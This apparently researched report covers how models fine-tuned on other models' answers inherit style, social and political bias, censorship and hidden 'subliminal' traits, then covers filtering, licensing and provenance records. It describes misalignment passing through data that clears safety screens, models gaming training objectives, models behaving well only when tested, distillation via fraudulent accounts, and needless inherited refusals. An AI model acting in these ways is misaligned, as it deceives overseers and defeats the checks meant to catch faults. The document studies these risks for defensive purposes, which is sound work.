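In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA students with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, many of them from conversations that users had shared online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal or better.

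Results were much worse on tests of knowledge. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT's answers | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to 6,000 similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

The broad collection lowered both students' scores. Format may explain part of the drop, because the benchmark counts only exact matches and the students learned to write long answers from the conversations. ChatGPT's answers to the 6,000 factual questions were only a few words long, so some of the improvement in the last row may also come from format.

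The students copied ChatGPT's style almost perfectly. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, the student with the most training data did so 81% of the time, and a second answer from ChatGPT did so 83% of the time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, a student's explanation of the difference between two machine-learning methods had an overview, a list and a closing summary, as ChatGPT's did, but its content was entirely wrong.

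Gudibande and colleagues concluded that this style misled the crowd workers, who lacked the expertise or time to find the errors. GPT-4 showed the same pattern as a judge. Most later training experiments on general instructions also rely on LLM judges, so inherited style may account for some of their reported gains.

The students also learned some of ChatGPT's caution. They wrote less toxic text after training because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does, much as RefAlign's student later learned its refusals from Llama. A developer who wants a safer student can therefore get some of that safety by training it on the source's answers.

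Later results overturn part of Gudibande and colleagues' conclusion. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on GPT-4's solutions made Mistral much more accurate at school mathematics, and style alone cannot explain that gain. Mistral was a better pretrained model than LLaMA, and the solutions covered the same kind of problem as the test. Gudibande and colleagues had already found that better pretrained models and targeted data helped most.

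Their view of facts has held up better, since Gekhman and colleagues also found that students learn unfamiliar facts slowly. A broad collection of ChatGPT's answers would probably teach a student to sound confident about warfarin without teaching it the alcohol limit, unless some answers stated the limit.

### Social and political bias

A source model can also pass on social biases that are not obvious in any single answer. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write short biographies of people in six professions, including nurses and software engineers. Most versions of the instructions introduced a gender bias, openly or subtly. The researchers mixed the generated biographies with real ones in sets of 3,600, of which 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% were generated, and fine-tuned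 the same Llama model on these sets.

The student then had to name the profession in 300 other real biographies for each profession, half of them about women. With every type of bias and at every share, its accuracy rose for men and fell for women. When Li and colleagues asked it to recommend salaries, it suggested higher ones than before for both sexes, but the increase was usually larger for men.

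One of their results comes closer to ordinary practice. Some of the biographies came from a neutral prompt, with no cue about gender and no attempt to balance the sexes. These produced the widest disparities in a test of hiring recommendations. A developer who simply asks a source model for examples could thus introduce a bias unintentionally.

Li and colleagues trained students on 2,833 examples for Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish cultures and tested them on 16 public datasets, with mixed results. When 10% or 20% of the data came from the model, students generally improved at tasks such as detecting hate speech. They got worse at tasks more closely related to the bias, such as detecting misogyny, and the decline grew with the model's share of the data. In stories, negative descriptions became more common for Arabic characters at the higher shares and less common for Spanish ones.

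The total amount of training data was fixed, so a larger share of model-written text meant less human text, and some of the harm could come from that loss. The source model was also a copy of the student, and the study left training on another model's data for future work. It therefore shows that fine-tuning can strengthen a bias the student already has, but gives less evidence about whether a student can pick up a new bias from a different source.

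The evidence on political bias is thinner. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier project, PoliTune, which used DPO to turn identical base models into left-leaning and right-leaning versions. Fine-tuning can evidently shift a model's political opinions, but PoliTune was designed to produce that shift, so it does not show how far a student would lean after training on everyday answers from a source model that nobody had asked to take sides.

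### Subliminal learning

In the experiments above, a reader could in principle have found the style or bias in the training text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, tried to rule this out. They told a model that it loved owls, then had it continue sequences of numbers with replies such as "285, 574, 384". They discarded any reply that did not follow a strict format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The training data contained neither the instruction about owls nor the word "owl", yet the student came to prefer owls.

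The journal *Nature* published the work in April 2026. Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students of GPT-4.1 sources mentioned the source's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time. Students whose source had no favourite mentioned that animal or tree 12% of the time. They also trained on numbers, so learning to write numbers does not explain the difference.

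Cloud and colleagues then looked for traces of the traits in the data. They asked language models to classify the text, showed models examples in a prompt instead of training on them, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the traits.

The researchers also repeated the experiment with more serious traits and more useful text. A misaligned source model wrote number sequences, and they removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666. A student trained on the filtered sequences still became misaligned and gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Preferences also passed from source to student through computer code.

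In the experiment closest to ordinary fine-tuning, a misaligned source model solved mathematics problems step by step. Cloud and colleagues kept only the solutions that reached the correct answer and showed no sign of misalignment. A student trained on these solutions still became misaligned, while students of aligned sources did not. The solutions would have passed the usual content checks for reference answers, and the harm appeared only when somebody asked the student about something else.

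The effect depended on the source and student sharing an origin. Training on numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano source changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier model. The *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, limits the claim to base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched".

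### Why unrelated text can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the result. If the source and the student start with the same parameters, one small enough training step on any of the source's outputs, whatever their subject, moves the student towards the source.

A simplified version shows why. Let both models start at parameters $\theta_0$, and let the source's later training, including whatever made it love owls, change its parameters by a small amount $\Delta$. For a given prompt, let $J$ describe how the model's output responds to small changes in the parameters. The source's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$. The overlap between this change and the source's own is

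$$\Delta^\top \left(\eta\, J^\top J \Delta\right) = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

A square is never negative, so the student cannot move away from the source. It moves towards the source whenever $\Delta$ affects the output, even if the prompt only asks for numbers. If the student started from a different initialization, the same parameters have different effects in the two models, and the outputs differ for many reasons besides $\Delta$. The two factors then no longer combine into a square, so the student is not guaranteed to move towards the source.

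This result gives only the direction of one small step, not how far a student will move after thousands of steps or whether a particular trait will become strong enough to notice. It also assumes that the student is trained on the source's full output, whereas SFT uses sampled text.

The owl test does not quite fit the theorem either. The source's preference for owls came from an instruction in its prompt, so its parameters were identical to the student's and $\Delta$ was zero. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that in such cases the instruction acts roughly like a fixed shift in the model's internal activations, and that training on the resulting text teaches the student to produce a similar shift without the instruction. In its tests, traits that such a shift could not induce in a model also failed to pass to students.

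Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the same mechanism in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The student learned to classify digits even though it trained only on images that weren't digits and matched only the source's outputs that didn't represent digit classes. This result is hard to explain by leftover clues in the data.

### How training choices change the effect

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank sets how many independent directions of change it allows. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that hidden preferences passed to the student best at intermediate ranks and not at all when training updated every weight. They concluded that the effect was too fragile to pass on preferences dependably.

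They also found that how often a student showed the trait depended on the system prompt used in the test. One student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving source model, with Qwen's standard system prompt. It mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 12.9% when tested with none. The original model's rate was 8.9%. The lower rate without the prompt offers developers limited reassurance, because a chatbot may well keep the system prompt it had in training.

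Five months later, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, corrected the claim about rank. When they chose the best learning rate for each rank separately, the peak at middle ranks disappeared and the lowest ranks passed on the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving source, a student with a rank-1 addition named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that updated all its weights.

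Feng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning also passed on the preference when the student had far more data, provided the extra data were new examples rather than repeats. Penalties that hold the student's weights near their starting values also strengthened the effect. All of these restrict how freely a student can fit its training data. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student restricted in this way tends to learn a simple general change, such as a preference for cats, rather than many small adjustments.

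The 87% is close to a worst case. For each setting, Feng and colleagues reported the result at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference while the student still wrote coherently. A developer would choose the rate that gave the best answers, and would probably see a weaker preference.

### How far the models must be related

Researchers have since found hidden inheritance between models with different origins, but it is much weaker. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small pretrained models whose developers had varied one ingredient at a time, such as the initial random weights or the order of the training data. They trained each source-student pair with many settings and counted a success when the student gave the source's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

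| Source and student | Successful runs | Median increase among successes, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and data | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

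Each type of pairing succeeded more often than expected by chance, so a shared starting point is not strictly necessary. But the medians leave out the unsuccessful runs, and an increase of 0.8 points would hardly matter to a user. These models are also far smaller than current chatbots. With larger models, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction for cats, dogs or tigers.

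Tang and colleagues also found part of the signal. They replaced the source's numbers with random ones, matching only how often each number appeared. Pythia students trained on these random numbers still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect, and OLMo students acquired 5% to 36%. A preference for an animal apparently makes a model choose some numbers slightly more often. No reader would notice this in a single answer, but a statistical comparison with an unbiased source's numbers might reveal it.

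Traits can pass to a student in more ways through written answers. Feng and colleagues describe an effect called phantom transfer, in which a source model with a preference, for example for the United Kingdom, answers ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Rules and an LLM judge then remove the answers that refer to the subject of the preference. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference, even if they come from other model families. But later work found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining answers, which people and LLM judges could often identify. These traces probably explain how the preference passes between model families, and they mean that part of the problem is imperfect filtering.

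### Traits that pass through a judge's scores

A source that only scores answers can also influence the student. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) had small students write lists of invented words or numbers, which were scored by a judge that preferred one animal. Each student then trained on its own lists with GRPO, so it never read anything the judge had written. In 17 of 48 combinations of student, judge, text and animals, the student's preference moved reliably towards the judge's.

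The shifts were small. A shift of 0.035 on Kim and Choi's scale changes the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7%, and in several of the successful cases the student's choice of animal did not change measurably. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges from another model family. But undesirable traits, such as a preference for rude or harsh answers, appeared in some students' answers.

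The judge in these experiments had no reference answer. Its score was the probability it assigned to the student's text, so irrelevant preferences could easily affect it. RefEval and rubrics direct the judge to specific content, which probably reduces the effect of such preferences, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Artificial traits and ordinary sources

Unlike the source model in the owl experiment, an ordinary aligned model has no instruction to think about owls all day. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues call the traits they studied simplistic and want research on more complex ones. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) trained students on numbers and found the source's trait in how the students represented images. It also leaves social biases for later work.

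*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) directly compares an ordinary source model with a misaligned one. It measures social bias with questions that do not contain enough information to answer, so the right reply is always "unknown". The table shows how the bias score of a Llama-3.1-8B student changed from its starting value, averaged over four stereotypes. A higher score means more bias.

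| Source and training text | After three passes through the data | After six passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary source, stories | −3.4 | −6.4 |
| Ordinary source, code | −7.9 | −6.9 |
| Misaligned source, stories | +21.6 | +22.0 |
| Misaligned source, code | +13.2 | +4.5 |

The ordinary source reduced measured bias in all four comparisons. This is the most encouraging result for a developer who uses a well-aligned source, though it covers only one student and one type of test. The score also depends on how often the student recognises that it lacks information, so some of the reduction may have come from the student answering "unknown" more readily, without any change in its stereotypes.

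By the theorem, the student moves towards the source, so it could pick up good traits as easily as bad ones. A student might therefore become more careful by training on answers from a careful, related model, even if the questions have nothing to do with carefulness. The danger is a source that seems aligned but isn't. Cloud and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to cheat on its training objectives and then writes harmless-looking reasoning for a student.

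Repeated training does not seem to make hidden traits grow. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed seven traits as each student became the source for the next, and the traits usually faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait became stronger, the model's writing got worse. By contrast, the visible biases that Li and colleagues studied grew over successive rounds of training and eventually lowered performance for the favoured groups as well. The difference may be that those biases were visible in the training text in every round.

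All these traits are preferences, biases or broad tendencies. None of the experiments tested whether a specific false belief can pass through unrelated text. For example, they did not test whether answers about cooking could pass on a source model's false belief that five drinks a day are safe with warfarin. For facts, errors in the answers themselves remain the better-documented risk.

### What the remedies do

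Filtering works on errors that people can describe. A script can flag every warfarin answer that allows more than two drinks a day, and removing answers that begin "I cannot" would probably have prevented some needless refusals by RefAlign's student. Bias is harder to filter because it may lie in the overall balance of the examples. Li and colleagues tried replacing words that identify a group, adding a warning that the text might be biased, and changing the loss so that model-written text resembled real text. Each method helped with some tasks and biases, but none worked for all.

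Filtering is a weak defense against hidden traits. Cloud and colleagues trained a student model on solutions that had passed a check for both correctness and alignment, and it still became misaligned. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also showed that harmful training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

Choosing a source from another model family protects much more against hidden traits. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, Mistral-7B's bias score rose by 19.3 points after training on data from a misaligned model in its own family, compared with 6.6 points after training on data from a misaligned Llama. OLMo-2-7B's score rose by 13.5 points with same-family data and fell by 2.7 with the Llama data. The protection is incomplete, since the Llama data still raised Mistral's score. A developer also has to know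 where both models came from, because two products with different names may share an earlier model, as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o probably do.

Using a reference model from a different family doesn't stop the student from learning visible errors. If a reference answer contains an error such as "five drinks a day", any student can learn it, whichever model wrote the answer. Switching families may also reduce how much the student learns. Ren and colleagues found that students tend to learn more from answers in a familiar style, and a closely related model is likely to have the most familiar style.

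If the source model is an unmodified copy of the student, it has no hidden trait that the student lacks, so according to the theorem the student should inherit nothing new. However, Li and colleagues found that a student's visible biases can still grow when it trains on its own text.

A majority vote among several sources removes only errors that they do not share, and it requires answers that can be compared, such as a daily limit. It offers no obvious protection against a trait carried by how often certain numbers or phrases appear. Mixing in answers from a trustworthy source may not help either, because *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that diluting harmful data with clean data can strengthen the harmful data's effect.

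In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, a penalty that kept the student close to its starting point protected facts the student had already learned, but different penalties with the same aim strengthened hidden preferences in Feng and colleagues' experiments. A developer who uses such a penalty to preserve knowledge should therefore test for unexpected traits rather than assume that a small change to the model is safe.

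Testing the finished student can catch either problem if the test includes the right questions. This is fairly straightforward for visible errors. A pharmacist can ask the student about warfarin in twenty different ways and check the limit each time. Crowd workers would be a poor substitute, because ChatGPT's style easily misled them in 2023.

When a trait is hidden, the tester may not know what to look for. Many of Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the source's favourite animal in short stories. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a source's preference for one colour can appear in the student as a preference for a different colour, so a test for the original trait could miss it. Nief and colleagues' results suggest testing both with and without the exact system prompt that users will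 get.

A control student makes such tests more informative. The developer trains a second copy of the student on answers to the same prompts from a source without the suspected trait, then compares the two students on a broad set of questions. Cloud and colleagues used this kind of comparison to show that 60% was unusual. The control requires a suitable second source and twice as much training. Even with a control, a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could still pass.

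The *Nature* paper therefore recommends checking where models and their training data came from, as well as how the models behave. Inspecting the student's weights may also become practical. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identified acquired traits from the LoRA adapter alone, but those traits were simple concepts such as animals and colours, and most of the experiments used a single model.

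## What released models and their documentation show

In the open training recipes of 2025 and 2026, language models write nearly all the fine-tuning answers. People supply many of the questions, design the filters and check samples. Some developers also remove other companies' names and Chinese political content from the answers, evidently because they expect a model trained on those answers to reproduce them. Outsiders find such traits in released models, but a model can also pick them up from the web, so outsiders can seldom tell from them which model wrote the training answers.

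### Who wrote the answers in open recipes

*Olmo 3* (2025) documents a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released along with their training data. The smaller of the two Olmo 3 Think models, which reason at length before answering, was fine-tuned with SFT on about 2.27 million examples. Judging by the sizes of the component datasets, Alibaba's QwQ-32B wrote more than three-quarters of the answers and DeepSeek R1 about an eighth. Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, had a separate set of 2.15 million examples, in which answers from GPT-4.1 replaced those from older OpenAI models.

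NVIDIA used more source models for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 3.7 million mathematics answers, and models from OpenAI, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai covered most other subjects. The table compares some parts of the two recipes.

| Recipe and subject | Source model | Examples | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, mathematics | QwQ-32B | 753,000 | Incomplete answers replaced or dropped |
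| Olmo 3 Think, Python | QwQ-32B | 467,000 | Test cases written by GPT-4.1 |
| Olmo 3 Think, precise instructions | QwQ-32B | 359,000 | Programs that test each constraint |
| Olmo 3 Think, chat and safety | DeepSeek R1 | 179,000 | General filters |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, contest programming | GPT-OSS-120B | 3.5 million | Rejection of failed attempts |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, code for graphics chips | DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B | 100,000 | Compiling, correctness and speed |
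| Nemotron 3 Ultra, chat | GLM-5 | Not given | Reward model picks the best of several |

The checks are strictest for answers that a program can run. A question about drinking alcohol while taking warfarin would fall under chat. Olmo's recipe would filter DeepSeek R1's reply for unclear licenses, unfinished reasoning and repetition, but wouldn't check whether the alcohol limit was correct. In NVIDIA's recipe, a reward model would choose among GLM-5's replies, which could all give the same wrong limit.

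Many of Olmo's chat questions came from real users' conversations with a chatbot. Others came from OpenAssistant, a volunteer-written collection, but DeepSeek R1 supplied new answers to them. In Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement learning, an LLM judge compares the student's answer with a reference, and some of these references are written by experts. About 7,100 of the 105,000 prompts are college-level exam questions with answers by subject experts. About 7,100 others come from an older fine-tuning set, which GPT-4.1 first rewrote for clarity.

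NVIDIA's staff planned how a simulated user should behave in long conversations, and outside vendors helped prepare difficult search tasks. For the safety data, a model translated each example into six languages, and a translation was kept only if, when translated back into English, it had a similarity of at least 0.8 to the original. This filter removed 10% to 15% of the examples in each language. Staff spot-checked the translations and confirmed that the filter caught clear failures, though a similarity score can miss an error such as a changed dose.

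A source model's answers can also be useful after further fine-tuning on them has stopped helping. More SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B made Olmo 3 Think worse. Its developers then paired those answers with much poorer ones from Qwen3 0.6B. After DPO on these pairs, the larger Olmo's accuracy on a 2025 mathematics contest rose from 66.2% to 70.7%. *Olmo 3* attributes such gains to the contrast between the two answers rather than the quality of the better one.

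*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which a reward model compares every student answer to a prompt with one fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4 31B, using several criteria. A student answer doesn't have to resemble Gemma's to score well.

Developers also filter answers to keep the new model from inheriting unwanted traits from the model that wrote them. Olmo's team removed answers that mentioned other model developers, contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values in their reasoning. Before training the larger model, they removed about 14,600 more examples that had irrelevant requests or answers with a non-Olmo identity. They also included 290 prompts about Olmo's identity. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) reports similar filters for "identity leaks" and Chinese characters in DeepSeek-V3.2's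 answers. These filters catch only what is visible in the text, so a model could still inherit traits that the text doesn't show.

### Models that give another company's name

In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) measured how often 16 models misidentified themselves. A questioner model asked each one up to 12 indirect questions, such as which organization a film detective would accuse of making the model, and repeated each question ten times. If the model was evasive, the questioner followed up as many as three times, more directly each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged the conversation.

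MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 82% of conversations, Qwen3.5-Plus in 74%, Step-3.5-Flash in 66% and Kimi-K2.5 in 61%. Models that named another developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B almost never made such claims.

Ordinary users would probably see fewer false claims, because several questions invite guesses or role-play. Most conversations also used the generic system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", whereas a company can use that prompt to state its chatbot's name. An automated judge labelled the conversations, and a manual check of some verdicts found that it had confused direct claims with hedged ones.

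The rates also changed sharply between versions. Kimi's fell from 61% in K2.5 to 11% in K2.6, and Qwen's fell from 74% in 3.5-Plus to 14% in 3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suggest that the later versions had better identity training. If so, a low rate is weak evidence about whose answers a model trained on, because a developer can correct the name a model gives itself without changing what else it inherited.

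A high rate of misidentification is also weak evidence that a model was fine-tuned on another model's answers. The web contains a lot of chatbot output, including replies that name the chatbot's maker, and a model can learn to produce similar replies from pretraining. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists a case where Google's Gemini-Pro, asked in Chinese, claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were more easily confused into identifying as Claude than as each other. Four reasoning models in the same study named the wrong family in only 4 of 320 trials.

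The value of a false name as evidence depends on how often it occurs without copied answers. Suppose that 80% of models trained on another company's answers make such a claim under questioning, and 40% of other models do. If half of all models trained on such answers, the probability that a model making the claim is one of them is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 0.67.$$

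The false name raises the probability only from one-half to two-thirds. The real rates are unknown because most companies do not disclose enough about their training data. Krishna and Jain likewise call their results correlational.

### Refusals and political restrictions

Evidence of inheritance is better when the source model is known. DeepSeek made six smaller models by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples from R1. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three other models did not flag as harmful. R1 usually skipped its reasoning and gave a stock reply favorable to China.

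The six students censored their answers to only 0.15% to 0.30% of these prompts, or about 15 to 30 each. Most of the refusals concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre. In one, the student called itself DeepSeek-R1 and then gave a stock refusal. A few censored answers probably got into the training data. The same wording from a model of unknown origin would be weaker evidence of this, since many models apologize and call themselves helpful and harmless.

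The researchers then tested how many censored answers it takes to pass on the restriction. They added censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mix. With ten such answers, the student model censored its answers to 82% of 200 new prompts about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. When they instead paired ten different questions with the same refusal, the rate was 98.5%. Scores in mathematics and science changed little, so a developer who tested only those subjects would miss the restriction.

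Other studies report different rates of censorship in released models. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the full R1 returned an error or an empty answer on only 12 of 646 sensitive topics, though many of its other answers left out relevant content. It cites an earlier study that found much more censorship in the distilled Qwen models. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-70B, apparently the largest distilled Llama model, refused to answer on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The rates are not directly comparable because the studies used different prompts and definitions, and the last one searched specifically for refusals.

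A 2026 test by the company CTGT found that censorship did not transfer from DeepSeek V4 Flash to a student model trained on its answers for financial tasks. CTGT compared models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and a similar one that did not mention it. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that DeepSeek's answer denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the student's answer was that the evidence showed they existed. In *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, CTGT's founder writes that the student was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and that its political answers remained similar to those it gave before the training.

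We would expect this result from the earlier experiments, since the models came from different families and the training answers were about finance. The result covers only one pair of models, and CTGT sells distilled models, although it says they don't use Chinese models. A general chatbot trained on DeepSeek's answers about history could turn out quite differently.

A model built on a Chinese model's weights starts with everything that model learned, unlike one trained only on its answers. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some that other developers had built on Chinese models. None was completely free of what the Chinese government calls information guidance, which includes selecting facts as well as refusing questions. The study was qualitative, so it does not show how often users would get such answers.

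Political refusals have other causes too:

- The host may block the answer. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions through its developer's own service but answered all 20 through another provider. Six of the refused questions were about Nintendo.
- A model may avoid politics in general. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1, as well as DeepSeek R1, refused political content with little sign of harmful intent.
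- Pretraining text may already be censored. Amed and Knockel (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM*, warn that models trained on such text are more likely to side with the state. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus leaned further towards Beijing's position when questioned in Chinese than when questioned in English.

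A control question helps separate these causes. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) asked 19 models to work with 50 factual claims critical of China and with harmless claims on other subjects. Ten models complied with requests about the China claims almost as often as with the others, within 10 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of the China requests and 70% of the others, so its refusals reflect general political caution. Even a much lower compliance rate on the China claims would not identify the source of a model's training answers.

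### Permission to train on another model's answers

In 2025, OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's commercial terms and Google's terms for the Gemini API had similar clauses. Companies revise their terms, so a developer needs to check the current version. The meaning of "competing" is open to argument. A hospital's tool for warfarin questions competes less obviously with ChatGPT than a general assistant does.

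In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms and regional restrictions. Anthropic objected to the false accounts and the lack of permission, but called distillation itself "widely used and legitimate", since companies routinely make smaller models from their own larger ones. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation in a long debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

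OpenAI made a similar accusation that month. According to Just Security, it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access limits and systematically collected its models' answers. Moonshot faced new accusations after it released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the Jamestown Foundation reports.

All of this comes from the accusers or from reports of their allegations, and Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. Account records are still better evidence than a model misidentifying itself. MiniMax and Kimi models often misidentified themselves in Krishna and Jain's test, which fits Anthropic's accusation. But Qwen3.5-Plus and Step-3.5-Flash did so about as often, and Anthropic's February accusation named neither Alibaba nor StepFun. The number of exchanges also does not show how many answers a company used for training, or which model it trained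 on them.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, usually come with more permissive licenses. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license and expressly allowed others to train on its output. Meta's Llama 3.1 license also allows this, but a developer who distributes the resulting model must put "Llama" at the start of its name. License conditions can also apply to developers who train on a dataset of other models' answers. *EngGPT2* (2026) used an NVIDIA dataset containing answers from Qwen and DeepSeek models, and notes that anyone who distributes a model trained on it must comply with both licenses.

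The license on the source model may not cover the questions or documents in a dataset. NVIDIA kept only about 21,700 sessions from a public set of more than 97,000 research sessions by GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, because the others had source material not cleared for commercial use. Anyone who reuses Olmo 3 Instruct's public data should check OpenAI's terms as well as the dataset's license, since GPT-4.1 wrote some of the answers.

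### What a fine-tuner can use now

For most projects, an open-weight model with a suitable license is the simplest choice. The loss of quality on general tasks is small. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. It may be further behind on medical questions, since it scored poorly for safety and ethics on HealthBench Professional.

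The highest-ranked source model may not produce the best student. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained students on different models' answers to the same prompts. Kimi-K3 had the highest benchmark score of the source models, 27.0, but its student had the lowest score of the students, 19.7. The best student scored 22.8 and learned from a mid-ranked source. The students also picked up the typical length of their source's reasoning. A developer can train small trial students on answers from a few permitted sources before paying for a full set.

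A developer who has permission to use a closed model should keep a record of that permission, including the terms in force when the model wrote the answers. Expert time is probably best spent on questions whose answers a program cannot check, such as the one about warfarin.

### Records for tracing an inherited fault

Public training data lets outsiders look for the origin of a fault. According to *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), the developers of OLMo 2 published its whole training mixture, including 939,000 SFT examples and 378,000 DPO examples. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) searched this data for examples that might explain how OLMo 2 states its confidence. For versions of Llama 3 8B, the search was limited to the later training data because Meta has not released the pretraining text.

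In *Represented but misread* (2026), fine-tuning improved models' judgements of whether statements were true but not their judgements of whether a person or an AI had written a text. The researchers searched the fine-tuning data and found examples of the first task but none of the second. They say this fits the idea that the examples caused the improvement, but that a search alone cannot establish it. Establishing it would require training another student without the examples.

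Deliberate markers can help trace a dataset. In the data for *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Qwen3.5-35B wrote the answers using instructions that included a constitution. Some answers contain invented facts about the assistant, including that its name is Cato and its home laboratory is DLAB. The researchers planted these facts for a check they later abandoned, but left them in the released data. If an unrelated model later called itself Cato from DLAB, this data would be a likely source, because those facts are far rarer on the web than the name ChatGPT. A developer could still filter these facts out of the data.

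For each training answer, a useful record would contain:

- the exact version of the source model, the date and the service that hosted it, since Kimi K2.6's refusals depended on the host
- the full prompt, including any system prompt, and the sampling settings
- the original answer and every later edit, with the model or person who made it
- the filters it passed, the name or role of anyone who checked its facts, and the license or terms that applied
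- the training stages that used it, and whether it served as a target, a judge's reference or half of a preference pair.

The developer should also keep a copy of the student after each training stage, because a fault in the finished model could have come from any of them. Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, went through SFT, reinforcement learning and then training on the token probabilities of more than ten specialist models. Rejected answers are worth keeping too, because they show what the filters removed and how often the source made a particular mistake.

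Few developers publish this much. Colville and colleagues note that the licenses of many Chinese open-weight models do not even require a product to name the model it is built on. With full records, someone who found that a student model's answers allowed five drinks a day on warfarin could test the saved copies to find the stage at which the error appeared, then search that stage's data for the drug's name. If the error came from one version of a source model, they could check that version's other medical answers, correct or remove the bad ones, and retrain from the last copy saved before the error appeared. If the retrained model gave the right limit, that would be good evidence that the bad answers had caused the error.
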